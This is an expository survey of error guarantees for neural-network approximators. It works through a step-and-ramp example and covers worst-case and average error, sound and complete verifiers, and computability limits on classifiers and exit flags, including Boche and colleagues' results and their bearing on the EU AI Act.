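# Worst-Case and Average-Case Error Guarantees for Neural-Network Approximators

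## What a guarantee about an approximation says

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights and biases. Training changes these numbers, usually over many small steps, until the network's outputs come close to those in a set of examples. The examples normally come from a function that the network's builders want to reproduce, such as one that gives the correct label for every image or the solution of an equation for every starting condition. This function is the *target function*, f. The *approximator*, g, is the computable function that stands in for f, here usually a trained network.

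Trained networks rarely match their targets everywhere. People who rely on one want to know where it errs, how large the error can get, or at least how large it is on average, and they would prefer a proof to a good record on test examples. Such a proof is possible only if a good approximator exists, some algorithm can find it, and some algorithm, perhaps a different one, can certify that it is good with a practical amount of data and computing time. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the next.

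### Exact emulation and approximation

The strictest requirement for an approximator g of a function f is *exact emulation*, which requires g(x) = f(x) for every admissible input x. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) also describes a looser requirement, *approximation under a metric*, where g only has to lie within a stated distance of f under a stated metric. The choice of metric matters because two functions can be far apart under one metric and almost identical under another, as the example below shows.

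Early researchers soon stopped seeking exact representations. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, remarked that requiring small networks of a fixed type to represent a continuous function exactly "is asking for too much". Exactness is a more realistic goal on a digital computer, which stores only finitely many different numbers. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, proved that networks can reproduce essentially any circuit on such a finite grid exactly and without rounding. Most of the difficulty comes from targets whose inputs range over a continuum.

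### A step and a ramp

Let the admissible inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1. The target is a step function, with f(x) = 0 for x below 1/2 and f(x) = 1 for x at or above 1/2. It could be a simple classifier that rejects every input below a threshold and accepts the rest.

The approximator has two ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is

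g(x) = 50 · ReLU(x − 0.49) − 50 · ReLU(x − 0.51).

Below 0.49 both units output 0. From 0.49 the first unit climbs with slope 50, so that g reaches 1 at 0.51, and from there the second unit cancels any further climb. The result is a ramp of half-width d = 0.01 centred on 1/2. It agrees with the step exactly on 98% of the interval. Inside the remaining strip, at a distance t from 1/2, it is off by

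½ · (1 − t/d),

and everything else about its error follows from that formula.

### Three forms of guarantee

Boche and colleagues write that someone who gives up exact emulation will still want either a description of the inputs on which the approximator deviates or a bound on its worst-case or average error.

The *worst-case error* is the largest error over all admissible inputs, which mathematicians call the supremum or uniform norm of f − g. For the ramp it is 1/2, at x = 1/2, where the target is 1 and the ramp is halfway up. No continuous g can do better. If c is the value of g at 1/2, the error there is |1 − c|. Just to the left, the target is 0 and g is close to c, so the error gets arbitrarily close to |c|. Since |1 − c| and |c| add up to at least 1, one of them must be at least 1/2. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, used the same kind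 of jump as a counterexample, and there the bound of 1/2 holds even with the jump point removed from the inputs.

The *average-case error* is the mean error under a stated probability distribution of inputs. If every number in [0, 1] is equally likely, the mean is the area between the two graphs: two triangles, each with base d and height 1/2. That makes d/2, or 0.005. The distribution is part of the claim. Draw the inputs evenly from [0.49, 0.51] instead, and the same network has an average error of 0.25. (Many authors average the squared error, which for the ramp under uniform inputs gives d/6, about 0.0017.)

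The *error set* is the set of inputs on which the error reaches a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires t to be at most 0.8d, so the error set is the interval [0.492, 0.508]. Nobody can write down the error set for a network with thousands of inputs. The useful substitute is an *exit flag*, an algorithm that reports for each input whether the approximator's answer is within tolerance.

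The measure of error a user needs depends on where the inputs come from. An attacker who has studied the ramp will submit 0.5 every time and get an error of 1/2 every time, so the average error of 0.005 offers no protection. In ordinary use, the inputs come from some distribution and the errors add up over many cases, so the average error is the relevant number and the worst-case error of 1/2 is needlessly alarming. Hornik made the same distinction, using uniform distance for a network that must do well on all inputs at once and average distance where the inputs are random. The error set suits an operator with a fallback, such as a self-driving car that can hand control to a person, because such an operator can tolerate large errors if they are flagged in time.

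An average can stop applying even if nobody is malicious. Suppose the ramp grades goods by weight and the suppliers learn where the threshold is. They will start shipping goods that just clear it, and the weights will no longer follow the uniform distribution used to calculate the 0.005 average.

### How the three forms relate

A worst-case bound implies an average-case bound of the same size under every distribution, because the mean error cannot exceed the maximum. The implied bound can be very loose. For the ramp, it is 1/2, which is a hundred times the true average. If the worst-case error is below the tolerance, the error set is also empty.

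A bound on the average error does not bound the worst-case error. Narrowing the ramp drives the average error towards zero but leaves the worst-case error unchanged. The average does limit the share of inputs with large errors, through *Markov's inequality*, which states that if the mean error is m, the probability of an error of t or more is at most m/t. If a fraction p of the inputs have errors of at least t, those inputs alone contribute at least p · t to the mean, so p · t cannot exceed m. The ramp has a mean error of 0.005, so at most 0.005/0.1 = 5% of inputs have an error of 0.1 or more. The true share is 1.6%, the length of [0.492, 0.508]. The bound is higher because it must also hold in the least favourable case, where 5% of the inputs have an error of exactly 0.1 and all others have none.

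| Half-width d | Slope | Worst-case error | Average error | Markov's bound on inputs with error ≥ 0.1 | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1/2 | 0.05 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1/2 | 0.005 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 1/2 | 0.00005 | 0.05% | 0.016% |

Markov's inequality limits how many bad inputs there are but gives no information about where they are, so an operator with a fallback cannot use it to build an exit flag that signals when to switch to the fallback.

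If the target f takes only whole-number values, as a classifier with numbered classes does, then any g that is everywhere less than 1/2 away from f gives f exactly when rounded to the nearest whole number. For class labels, a worst-case guarantee below 1/2 therefore amounts to exact emulation. Boche and colleagues use this fact to carry their results from one to the other.

The ramp is exactly at the threshold. Rounding it, with halves going up, turns it back into the step. But near x = 1/2 a computer would have to decide whether g(x) is equal to 1/2 or slightly below it, and no algorithm can do that for real numbers in general. The last part of this section explains why.

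### What the universal approximation theorem promises

The best-known result about networks as approximators is the universal approximation theorem. In Cybenko's version, for any continuous function on the n-dimensional unit cube and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the function at every point of the cube. The hidden units must be continuous and *sigmoidal*, meaning that their output tends to 0 as the input goes to −∞ and to 1 as it goes to +∞. The two-unit ramp meets both conditions, so the theorem also holds for ReLU networks, which can use a ramp in place of each sigmoidal unit.

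Hornik proved the result for both uniform and average distance, assuming hidden units that are bounded and not constant. The uniform version also requires the units and the target to be continuous, while the average version allows the target to jump. Ramps can get arbitrarily close to the step on average, but their worst-case error is never below 1/2, which is why the uniform version needs a continuous target.

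Later work covers a much wider class of networks. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) showed that, under mild conditions, a family of feedforward networks is universal if and only if it contains at least one nonlinearity that is not affine (a linear map plus a constant). Practically every architecture in use meets this condition. They conclude that approximation power is a baseline and is of little help to an engineer choosing an architecture.

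The theorem guarantees only that a good approximating network exists. Cybenko assumed that the networks could not come close to some continuous function and derived a contradiction. This argument doesn't construct a network, and it allows any number of units and weights of any size. Other proofs do construct one, but they require full knowledge of the target function, whereas training starts from a finite list of examples. The theorem also doesn't certify that a particular trained network is accurate, and the good network it guarantees may be far larger.

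For classifiers, Cybenko proved something closer to an average-case guarantee. If the cube is divided into finitely many regions, each with a label, some network matches the labels to within ε except on a set of inputs with total volume below ε. He acknowledged that the network must get some points wrong because it is continuous, and that the theorem does not determine where those points are. For a single closed region, he proved that some network is right everywhere inside the region and everywhere at least ε away from it, so any mistakes lie in a thin shell around the boundary. For many purposes, knowing where errors can occur is more useful than a bound on their volume alone.

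### Sound and complete certifiers

A *certifier* is an algorithm that examines an approximator and decides whether to accept it as meeting an error bound. It is *sound* if it accepts only approximators that meet the bound, and *complete* if it accepts every approximator that does. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a certifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

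*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a less trivial example, a certifier that searches for an input that violates the bound and accepts if it finds none. This certifier is complete, since an approximator that satisfies the bound has no such input, but it is not sound. Suppose it uses 100 random inputs to test the false claim that the ramp's error always stays below 0.1. About one time in five, all 100 inputs miss the interval [0.492, 0.508], and the certifier accepts the claim. With the narrowest ramp in the table, it would nearly always accept.

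Sound methods usually compute a range that certainly contains all the outputs, then check that the whole range is acceptable. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of network decisions, gives the standard explanation that such methods are incomplete because the range may be too wide to confirm a true property. The verifier then has to return "don't know".

The ramp shows this. Its output is exactly 1 for inputs from 0.51 to 1, so its error there is zero. The crudest sound method bounds each unit separately. The first term lies between 1 and 25.5 and the second between 0 and 24.5, so this method bounds their difference only between −23.5 and 25.5. That range is correct but too wide to be useful, because the method does not account for the two terms rising together. Dividing the inputs into 245 pieces of width 0.002 narrows the range on each piece to between 0.9 and 1.1, which confirms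 an error of at most 0.1. Modern verifiers use a similar approach, called branch and bound, with much better bounds on each piece.

People who build these tools care more about soundness. In the field's annual competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

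Even a sound certifier proves things only about the mathematical object it analyzes. Most certifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, while the deployed program rounds at every step. Szász and colleagues point out that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 in single-precision arithmetic and 1 in double precision. They proved that a certifier can be sound for the real-number network and still fail to bound the outputs of the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues similarly acknowledge in their rules that whether an input very close to the boundary of a property counts as a violation can depend on numerical details of the execution.

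### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

Every example so far has had an algorithm that performs the task, though with some drawback. For certain tasks, no algorithm exists. Proving this requires a definition of "algorithm", and the usual one is the *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It is a device with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that such a machine can compute anything that any procedure can. If a Turing machine cannot compute something, no computer that anyone could build can compute it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* calls such impossibility proofs very strong because the machine has unlimited memory and time.

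The classic impossible task is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Wikipedia's *Halting problem* credits the impossibility proof to Turing's 1936 work, though his paper dealt with closely related questions, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. If a program H always gave the right answer, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops on its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When run on its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

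If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. The set of halting programs is therefore *semi-decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can confirm membership in finite time for any member, but may run forever on a non-member. A set is *decidable* if an algorithm always answers yes or no in finite time.

Real numbers need more care, because most of them have infinitely many digits and a computation can read only finitely many. Around 1912, Émile Borel called a number computable if one can obtain a fraction as close to it as desired. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace this definition through Turing to the present. Fractions that approximate a number work better than its digits. Pauly, in *Computation with Real Numbers*, gives the example of a program that multiplies by 3 an input beginning 0.333…. After any number of 3s, the next digit might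 push the product below 1 or above it, so the program can never safely write the first digit of its answer. With fractions, it can report a number near 1.

A *computable real function* is one whose value an algorithm can compute to any requested precision, given precise enough approximations of the input. The ramp is computable because its slope is at most 50, so knowing x to within 0.00002 is enough to give g(x) to within 0.001. The step is not computable, because when x is exactly 1/2, every finite approximation of x is also compatible with numbers slightly below 1/2, where the target is 0. The same reasoning shows that every computable real function is continuous, which Borel had already noticed.

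The simpler, underlying obstacle is that no algorithm can decide whether two real numbers are equal. If they differ, sufficiently good approximations will eventually show it, but if they are equal, all the approximations agree and the program can never stop and declare them equal. Inequality is therefore semi-decidable, but equality is not. Some software for exact arithmetic is designed around this limit. In *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), a comparison can return true, false or indeterminate, and "indeterminate" does not count as an error.

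Even a method that inspects the programs generating the two numbers cannot always compare them, because it could then solve the halting problem. Take any program and let x be 2^−k if it stops at step k, and 0 if it never stops. This x is computable, because we can run the program for n steps and output 2^−k if it stopped at step k and 0 otherwise, which is within 2^−n of x. But deciding whether x = 0 means deciding whether the program runs forever. The same holds for computing the step function f, since f(1/2 − x) is 1 if the program runs forever and 0 if it stops. An algorithm that computed f to within any error below 1/2 would therefore solve the halting problem.

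*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) notes that an algorithm can decide whether two fractions are equal, but not whether two computable reals are. So *quantisation*, which replaces the continuum with a discrete set of representable values, changes what is possible. For example, if the inputs are the multiples of 0.01, a ramp that climbs from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.50 reproduces the step exactly.

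On the continuum, a program cannot always decide whether an input is in the error set of the original ramp. The inputs within tolerance are those below 0.492 or above 0.508, and a program can confirm either fact in finite time when it is true. At exactly 0.492, it will run forever. General theorems about exit flags build on this kind of failure, but a user who accepts some slack can avoid it here. The program can test at the same time whether x lies outside [0.492, 0.508] and whether it lies strictly between 0.491 and 0.509. At least one of these is always true, so the program can clear the input or raise the flag according to which it confirms first. Pauly uses the same method to find where an increasing function crosses zero, testing two points at once because at most one of them can be the crossing. For the ramp, the method occasionally raises a false alarm on inputs within 0.001 of the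 error set.

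## Proofs that exact emulation and error detection cannot be computed

No program computes the step function on the real numbers. Even for the ramp, there are inputs at which a program cannot determine whether the error is within tolerance. Boche and colleagues prove general versions of both facts, for classifiers and for exit flags. (Proposition numbers below follow the 2025 journal version of their paper.) They use the term *Type 1 failure* for a problem that no algorithm solves, meaning that every algorithm has an input on which its answer has no guarantee. Type 1 failure is a property of the target function, so a neural network has no advantage over a decision tree or a handwritten program, and more training data cannot help. Researchers have found such failures in optimisation, signal processing and information theory. Boche and Pohl (2022) give the example of calculating the first derivative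 of a continuously differentiable function.

### When a classifier is computable

A classifier f assigns one of C labels to every input in a domain D. For greyscale images of height h and width w, D could be all h × w grids of numbers between 0 and 255. Class i is the set of inputs with label i. In this framework, a program receives an input as a computable sequence of approximations, so "input" below means a point whose coordinates are computable numbers.

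Proposition 3.3 states that f is computable if and only if every class is semi-decidable, meaning that for each label, some program halts on exactly the inputs with that label. If f is computable, a program can compute f(x) to within 1/4, and the nearest whole number is the label. Conversely, if every class is semi-decidable, an algorithm can run the C programs on x, one step each in turn. Since x has exactly one label, exactly one program halts, and it identifies the label. If one class lacks such a program, the search may never end on that class's members.

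The paper's formal definition of semi-decidability (Definition 3.1) is too permissive for these proofs. It requires a computable function that equals 1 on the set A and 0 elsewhere in its domain, but the domain can be A itself, so the constant function 1 satisfies it. Read literally, the definition makes every set semi-decidable. The proofs need the version in Remark 3.2, which requires a machine that can take any input from D and identifies every member of A in finite time, but may run forever on other inputs.

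Boche and colleagues give a simple classifier that meets the condition. Its inputs are the numbers in (0, 1), with label 1, and those in (2, 3), with label 2. A program can classify an input by comparing it with 1.5. The comparison always ends because no input equals 1.5.

### Where classes touch

Proposition 3.5 states that f is not computable if two of its classes are at distance zero, meaning that they contain points arbitrarily close to each other. This is slightly too strong. If D consists of the intervals (0, 1) and (1, 2), and each interval has its own label, the distance between the classes is zero. Yet a program can classify every input by comparing it with 1, because no input equals 1.

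The proposition becomes correct if we also require that D contain a computable point p with inputs from both classes arbitrarily close to it. At least one of the two classes has a different label from p. A program that computes f must output the label of p after reading finitely many approximations of p, say to within one part in a billion. Some input from the class with a different label is closer to p than that and is compatible with everything the program has read, so the program wrongly gives that input the label of p.

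No classifier f with more than one label is computable on an interval D. The proof is by bisection. Suppose that a program M computes f, and that inputs a < b have different labels. We use M to find the label of the midpoint, which cannot match the labels at both ends, so at least one half of the interval still has differently labelled ends. We keep that half (the left one if both qualify) and repeat. After k rounds the ends are (b − a)/2^k apart, and they converge to a single point p. This point is a valid input because it lies in the interval D and is computable, since the bisection approximates it to any precision. When M runs on p, it stops after reading finitely many approximations, and from some round onwards both ends of the bisection interval are compatible with what it read. M must then give both ends the same label, but their labels differ, so M cannot exist.

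For example, if the threshold is 1/3, bisecting [0, 1] produces the intervals [0, 0.5], [0.25, 0.5], [0.25, 0.375] and so on, which converge to 1/3. Exact classification fails there for the same reason it fails for the step at 1/2.

The argument also works in many dimensions, since any two inputs in a box are the ends of a line segment. For example, gradually changing every pixel can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. If the target function labels every image in between, the label has to change somewhere, and a program that supposedly computes the labels exactly could be used to find an image where it fails. Boche and colleagues expect most real classification problems to be like this because the problems come from continuous processes.

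Many users want a classifier to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as distorted images or objects of a new type. The same obstacle prevents this safety measure. In the example with (0, 1) and (2, 3), the measure means extending the domain to (0, 3) and adding a third label, "neither", for the numbers from 1 to 2. The extended classifier is no longer computable. Boche and colleagues point out (Remark 3.6) that this happens whenever the extra class fills the gaps in a connected domain.

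### Why continuity alone does not prove it

A computable classifier on an interval of real numbers must be constant, because computable functions are continuous and a continuous function on an interval cannot jump from one whole number to another. Boche and colleagues use this argument when they state that only trivial subsets of the line are decidable. However, they define computability only on the computable reals. The argument is not sufficient there, because that set has a gap at every noncomputable number, and a continuous function can jump across a gap.

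The same problem arises with fractions. A classifier can label a fraction 1 if it is below √2 and 2 if it is above. No fraction equals √2, so every fraction has the same label as all fractions close enough to it. The classifier is therefore continuous on the fractions despite having two labels, and it is computable.

Since √2 is a computable real, a similar cut through the computable reals needs a non-computable number. We can construct one by first listing all Turing machines in a fixed order. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) describes the standard way to do this, which gives each machine a natural number as its code. Let c be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth decimal digit is 1 if machine n eventually halts on an empty tape and 0 if it runs forever. A program that could approximate c to any precision could compute these digits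 and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so c is not computable. A classifier that labels every number below c with 1 and every number above it with 2 is therefore continuous everywhere on the computable reals, because it jumps only at c, which is not one of them.

No program can compute the classifier that splits the line at c, because one could use it to calculate c by bisection. Continuity alone does not prove this, because the computable reals are *totally disconnected*, which means that their only connected pieces are single points. Between any two of them lies a non-computable number like c. An appendix to the paper describes an alternative model in which an external source, called an oracle, can supply approximations of any real number. In that model, c is itself a possible input, the inputs form a connected line, and the short argument from continuity is valid.

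### Exit flags

If exact emulation is impossible, a user might accept errors as long as a program flags them. For a target f, an approximator g and a tolerance ε, an exact exit flag outputs 1 if |f(x) − g(x)| < ε and 0 otherwise. This flag is a binary classifier, so the results above apply to it.

By Proposition 4.1, an exact flag is computable if and only if the *error-free set*, the set of inputs with an error below ε, is decidable. A weaker flag, which confirms every correct answer but may run forever on errors, exists if and only if the error-free set is semi-decidable. By Remark 4.2, a flag that confirms every error but may run forever on correct answers exists if and only if the error set is semi-decidable.

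A computable classifier on an interval assigns the same label to every input, and so does a computable exit flag. An exact flag therefore cannot be computed when the approximator is within tolerance on some inputs and outside it on others, which is the only case where a flag is needed.

Corollary 4.3 states that, on a connected domain, a target has an approximator with a decidable error-free set if and only if some computable function stays within ε of the target everywhere. If such a function exists, it can serve as the approximator, with a flag that always outputs 1. The converse fails for approximators that are wrong everywhere. Suppose the target is the step function, the tolerance is 0.1, and the approximator is the constant 5. The error is always at least 4, so the error-free set is empty, and a flag that always outputs 0 is exact and computable. But no computable function stays within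 0.1 of the step function. The corollary holds if the error-free set is required to contain at least one input. The flag must then output 1 at that input and, because the domain is connected, everywhere else, so the approximator stays within tolerance on the whole domain.

For class labels and a tolerance below 1/2, staying within tolerance everywhere means emulating the target exactly. This is impossible on an interval unless the target has a single label. Boche and colleagues conclude that exit flags may sometimes be useful but do not solve the problem of Type 1 failure in classification.

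The paper also remarks, too optimistically, that an exact flag can be constructed for any ε if the target f is computable. Let the target be f(x) = x on the whole line and the approximator g(x) = 0, both of which are computable. The error is |x|, so the error-free set is the interval (−ε, ε). An exact flag would have to output 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, and no computable function on the line does that. With a computable target, a program can still calculate the error to any precision, so, as with the ramp, it fails to return an answer only at inputs where the error is exactly ε.

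### The sign function

Boche and colleagues use the sign function to show that confirming correct answers can be possible even when the target is not computable. The target is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive numbers, and the approximator is

g(x) = (2/π) · arctan(x),

a smooth curve that rises from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right. For a tolerance of 0.1, the error is below the tolerance when |x| exceeds about 6.31. A program can confirm this for every x for which it is true, so the error-free set is semi-decidable. Replacing x with 1,000x makes the curve steeper and reduces the threshold to about 0.0063. It can come as close to zero as anyone likes, but it cannot disappear. The target jumps by 2 at zero, so any continuous function has a worst-case error of at least 1 there, by the same reasoning that gave 1/2 for the step.

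The example depends on the value of the target at zero. Many textbooks set the sign of 0 to 0, and the arctan curve also passes through 0 there. Zero is then an isolated correct point with errors on both sides. To confirm that the output there is correct, a program would have to confirm that x = 0. No program can do this, and *Computability of the Zero-Error Capacity of Noisy Channels* (2020) contains another proof of that. The error-free set would therefore not be semi-decidable. Setting the sign of 0 to 1 or −1 avoids the problem.

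With that change, a program can do more than Boche and colleagues claim. If |x| is below the threshold, the curve lies strictly between −0.9 and 0.9, which is more than 0.1 away from both possible values of the target. The program can then confirm an error without determining the sign of x. It can also confirm correct answers above the threshold, so it fails to return an answer only at the two threshold points. Although the target is not computable, the situation is in practice the same as for f(x) = x and g(x) = 0. In both cases the program fails only because it cannot test two real numbers for equality, and a flag with some slack around the tolerance avoids that test.

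### A target that encodes the halting problem

Some targets defeat error detection for a reason that has nothing to do with equality. The following example uses the numbered list of Turing machines again, this time starting from 0. Let

I_n = [4^−(n+1), 2 · 4^−(n+1)], for n = 0, 1, 2, …

The domain is the union of intervals I_n that shrink towards 0, with gaps between them. The first three are [1/4, 1/2], [1/16, 1/8] and [1/64, 1/32]. The domain does not include 0. On I_n, the target is 1 if machine n halts on an empty tape and 0 if it runs forever.

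A program can find which interval an input belongs to by comparing the input with a number in each gap, such as 3/16 and 3/64. Every comparison ends because no input lies in a gap. The target is constant on each interval, so it is continuous on its domain. However, no program computes it, because its label at 4^−(n+1), a fraction that a computer can store exactly, is the answer to the halting problem for machine n.

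If the approximator is the constant 0 and the tolerance is 1/2, the errors are the inputs in intervals whose machine halts. To confirm an error, a program finds n, runs machine n and raises the flag when the machine halts. The approximator is correct when the machine never halts, but no program can confirm this in every case. If one could, running it alongside the program that confirms errors would solve the halting problem. If the approximator is the constant 1 instead, a program can confirm every correct answer, but no program can confirm every error.

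| Target | Approximator | Tolerance | Can a program confirm every correct answer? | Can it confirm every error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, on the whole line | 0 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes, except at −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Sign of x, with the sign of 0 set to 1 | (2/π) · arctan(x) | 0.1 | Yes | Yes, except at two points near −6.31 and 6.31 |
| Halting example | 0 | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Halting example | 1 | 1/2 | Yes | No |

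With two labels, detecting every error is as hard as classifying every input correctly, so a better approximator would not make an exact flag computable. Suppose that a computable approximator always outputs 0 or 1 and has a computable exact flag. A program could then compute the target exactly by returning the approximator's answer when the flag outputs 1 and the other label when the flag outputs 0.

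The target in the halting example is uncomputable because computing its labels would require solving the halting problem. Proposition 3.5 in its original form instead attributes the failure to the distance between the two classes, which is zero because intervals of both kinds get arbitrarily close to 0. If the labels were 1 for even n and 0 for odd n, the intervals would be the same and the distance would still be zero, but a program could find n and output the right label.

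For neural networks, however, the alternating labels are as bad as the halting ones if the standard is worst-case error. Any network with continuous units is continuous at 0, even though 0 is not an input. If its value there is c, its outputs on the intervals get closer and closer to c as n grows. Among those intervals, infinitely many have the label 1 and infinitely many have the label 0, so the worst-case error is at least the larger of |1 − c| and |c|, and hence at least 1/2. For the halting labels, this requires a list with infinitely many machines that halt and infinitely many that do not. The usual lists have both, because adding unused states to a machine gives it a new number without changing what it does. The constant network with output 1/2 achieves the bound, so nothing better exists. (The average error can be far smaller, because the intervals shrink so fast.)

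This argument does not apply to programs that are not networks, because they need not be continuous at 0. Such a program can compute the alternating labels exactly, but it cannot keep its error below 1/2 on every input for the halting labels, because rounding its output would then solve the halting problem.

### Which failure occurs in practice

Slack removes the boundary problem but does not help with the halting example, where the approximator 0 is either exactly right or off by 1, so its error is never close to the tolerance. Restricting the inputs to fractions also does not help, because no single program labels all the intervals correctly. A flag that is never wrong must leave some inputs undecided. It can mark an interval as error-free if someone has proved that the interval's machine runs forever, but no program can produce such a proof for every machine that runs forever.

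Boche and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their appendix. They consider undecidable sets much rarer on the natural numbers, where equality is easy to test, than on the real line. Their results on classifiers concern boundaries and do not show that labeling medical images, for example, involves an undecidable problem like the halting problem.

Even a proof that uses an undecidable set does not settle which kind of failure is present. *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2025) discusses reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as in magnetic resonance imaging. A standard method called basis pursuit picks an image whose entries have the smallest total size among all images that fit the measurements to within a fixed noise level. No Turing machine can do this for every measurement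 matrix of a given size, for noise levels between 0 and 1/4. This holds even if all the matrices are well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data have only moderate effects. The proof uses a sequence of reconstruction problems to encode a set that is semi-decidable but not decidable.

Yet the same paper reports that the version with real numbers can be solved on a Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly and can test them for equality. This suggests that the obstacle in basis pursuit is having to approximate real numbers, not a hidden halting problem. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and noise in physical devices may rule it out. The paper also notes that the impossibility result covers a very broad class of matrices, so a program for a narrower class might succeed.

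### Zero-error classifiers

A gap between the classes helps only if the program contains a point inside it. In the example with (0, 1) and (2, 3), someone had already chosen 1.5. In *Turing Meets Machine Learning*, Boche, Böck and colleagues (2023) studied to what extent a computer can make this choice. Their model comes from support-vector machines, an older machine-learning method that separates two classes with a flat surface, or hyperplane. They examined whether a Turing machine can compute the distance between the separated supports of two smooth functions, and the hyperplanes that separate them. The support of a function is roughly the region where it is not zero.

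Böck later presented the work as a poster, listed by the *Workshop on Information Theory and Related Fields* (2024) as "Uncomputability of Zero-Error Classifiers". The work was partly motivated by a legal concern that someone has to be accountable for the decisions of automated systems if they run critical infrastructure. The authors wanted a sound theoretical basis for judging whether such a system works as intended.

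### Self-driving cars and the EU AI Act

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025) connect computability to the law. Regulators have proposed that AI systems should be transparent, meaning that legislators, operators and the people affected can see which factors determined a decision. Boche et al. look for a minimum technical condition for transparency. A real number can be represented by many sequences of approximations, and they require that a program's result depend only on the number, not on which sequence represents it. They prove (Theorem 2.19) that a program with this property can realise a target function if and only if the target is computable. For any other target, every program fails on some representation of some input. If transparency requires this property, Type 1 failure rules it out.

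Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to classifiers in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*. Because a classifier is uncomputable when its classes touch, they concluded that requirements in the Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, such as transparency and a right to explanation, "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware".

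They made a similar argument about whether an autonomous system can recognise a task it cannot handle and call a human instead, a question that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel had both raised. A system that always did so correctly would contain an exact exit flag, so the answer is no for targets that are not computable. In the journal paper, Boche and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a human on call. Where computability limits the car's performance, nobody can guarantee that it will ask for help.

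This follows for a car that must ask for help exactly when it is wrong. A car that may also ask when it is right has an easier task. In the sign example, a program that requests help for every input up to 6.31 and for some slightly above it never misses an error, though it makes a few unnecessary requests. A car would have to either miss errors or ask for help on a large share of the inputs it handles correctly only if driving contained a problem like the halting example, and nobody has shown that it does.

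The legal argument also relies on a strict notion of transparency. The rule "reject every parcel that weighs less than 500 grams" is easy to understand, and courts can apply it. But it is a step function, so no program computes it on the real numbers, and by the standard of Theorem 2.19 no digital scale can implement it transparently. The difficulty arises only for parcels that weigh exactly 500 grams, to infinitely many decimal places.

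Boche, Fono and Kutyniok acknowledge much of this. In the paper on the AI Act, they call their notion of trustworthiness "rather strict", add that other notions are easier to put into practice, and stress that the results depend heavily on how one describes the task. The journal paper warns against concluding that autonomous systems are generally prone to failure, because it is unclear how far non-computability limits their practical performance. In their view, the results rule out compliance with legal requirements in a strict technical sense, so weaker evidence such as statistical testing will have to do. They even consider it possible that self-driving cars will win acceptance without such a guarantee by having fewer accidents than human drivers, although they expect disputes over liability when accidents happen.

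## Proofs that an accurate network can exist and still not be computable from data

In the failures described so far, no algorithm could compute the target, so better training could not have helped. Boche and colleagues use the term *Type 2 failure* for a different case, in which every problem in some class has a computable solution but no single learning algorithm can find the solutions to all of them from data.

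### Two problems that look the same

Suppose a device measures two unknown numbers, x₁ and x₂, but records only the combination a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, which comes to 1. Infinitely many pairs fit. A standard way to choose one is to minimise

|x₁| + |x₂| + |a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ − 1|,

which favours answers with few nonzero entries. If a₁ is 2.001 and a₂ is 2, the only minimiser is about (0.49975, 0), because the larger coefficient accounts for the measurement more cheaply. If we swap the coefficients, it is (0, 0.49975). If both are exactly 2, then (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and every mixture of the two are minimisers.

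For each choice of coefficients, some network outputs a correct pair, but a program that has to find this network gets the coefficients only as approximations. Suppose both coefficients equal 2. The program must answer with some pair p after reading finitely many approximations. If we increase one coefficient by so little that those approximations are still valid, the program can still answer p. The correct answer, however, is now close to (1/2, 0) or to (0, 1/2), depending on which coefficient we increased. These two points are about 0.71 apart, so p is at least 0.35 from one of them, and the program has an error of about that size or more on some problem.

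Lemma B.1 of Boche and colleagues generalises this argument. It needs two sequences of problems. As the sequences go on, the data of the paired problems become indistinguishable, but their correct solutions stay more than e apart. The conclusion is that every algorithm has an error above e/3 on some problem:

1. Suppose that an algorithm has an error of at most e/3 on every problem.
2. Computable functions are continuous, so for a pair late enough in the sequences, the algorithm's two outputs differ by less than e/3.
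3. Go from a correct solution of the first problem to the output for it, then to the output for the second problem, then to a correct solution of the second. The three steps together cover less than e.
4. The correct solutions are more than e apart, which is a contradiction.

The fraction 1/3 is a convenience. Any fraction below 1/2 works, because the two outputs can be made as close as we like.

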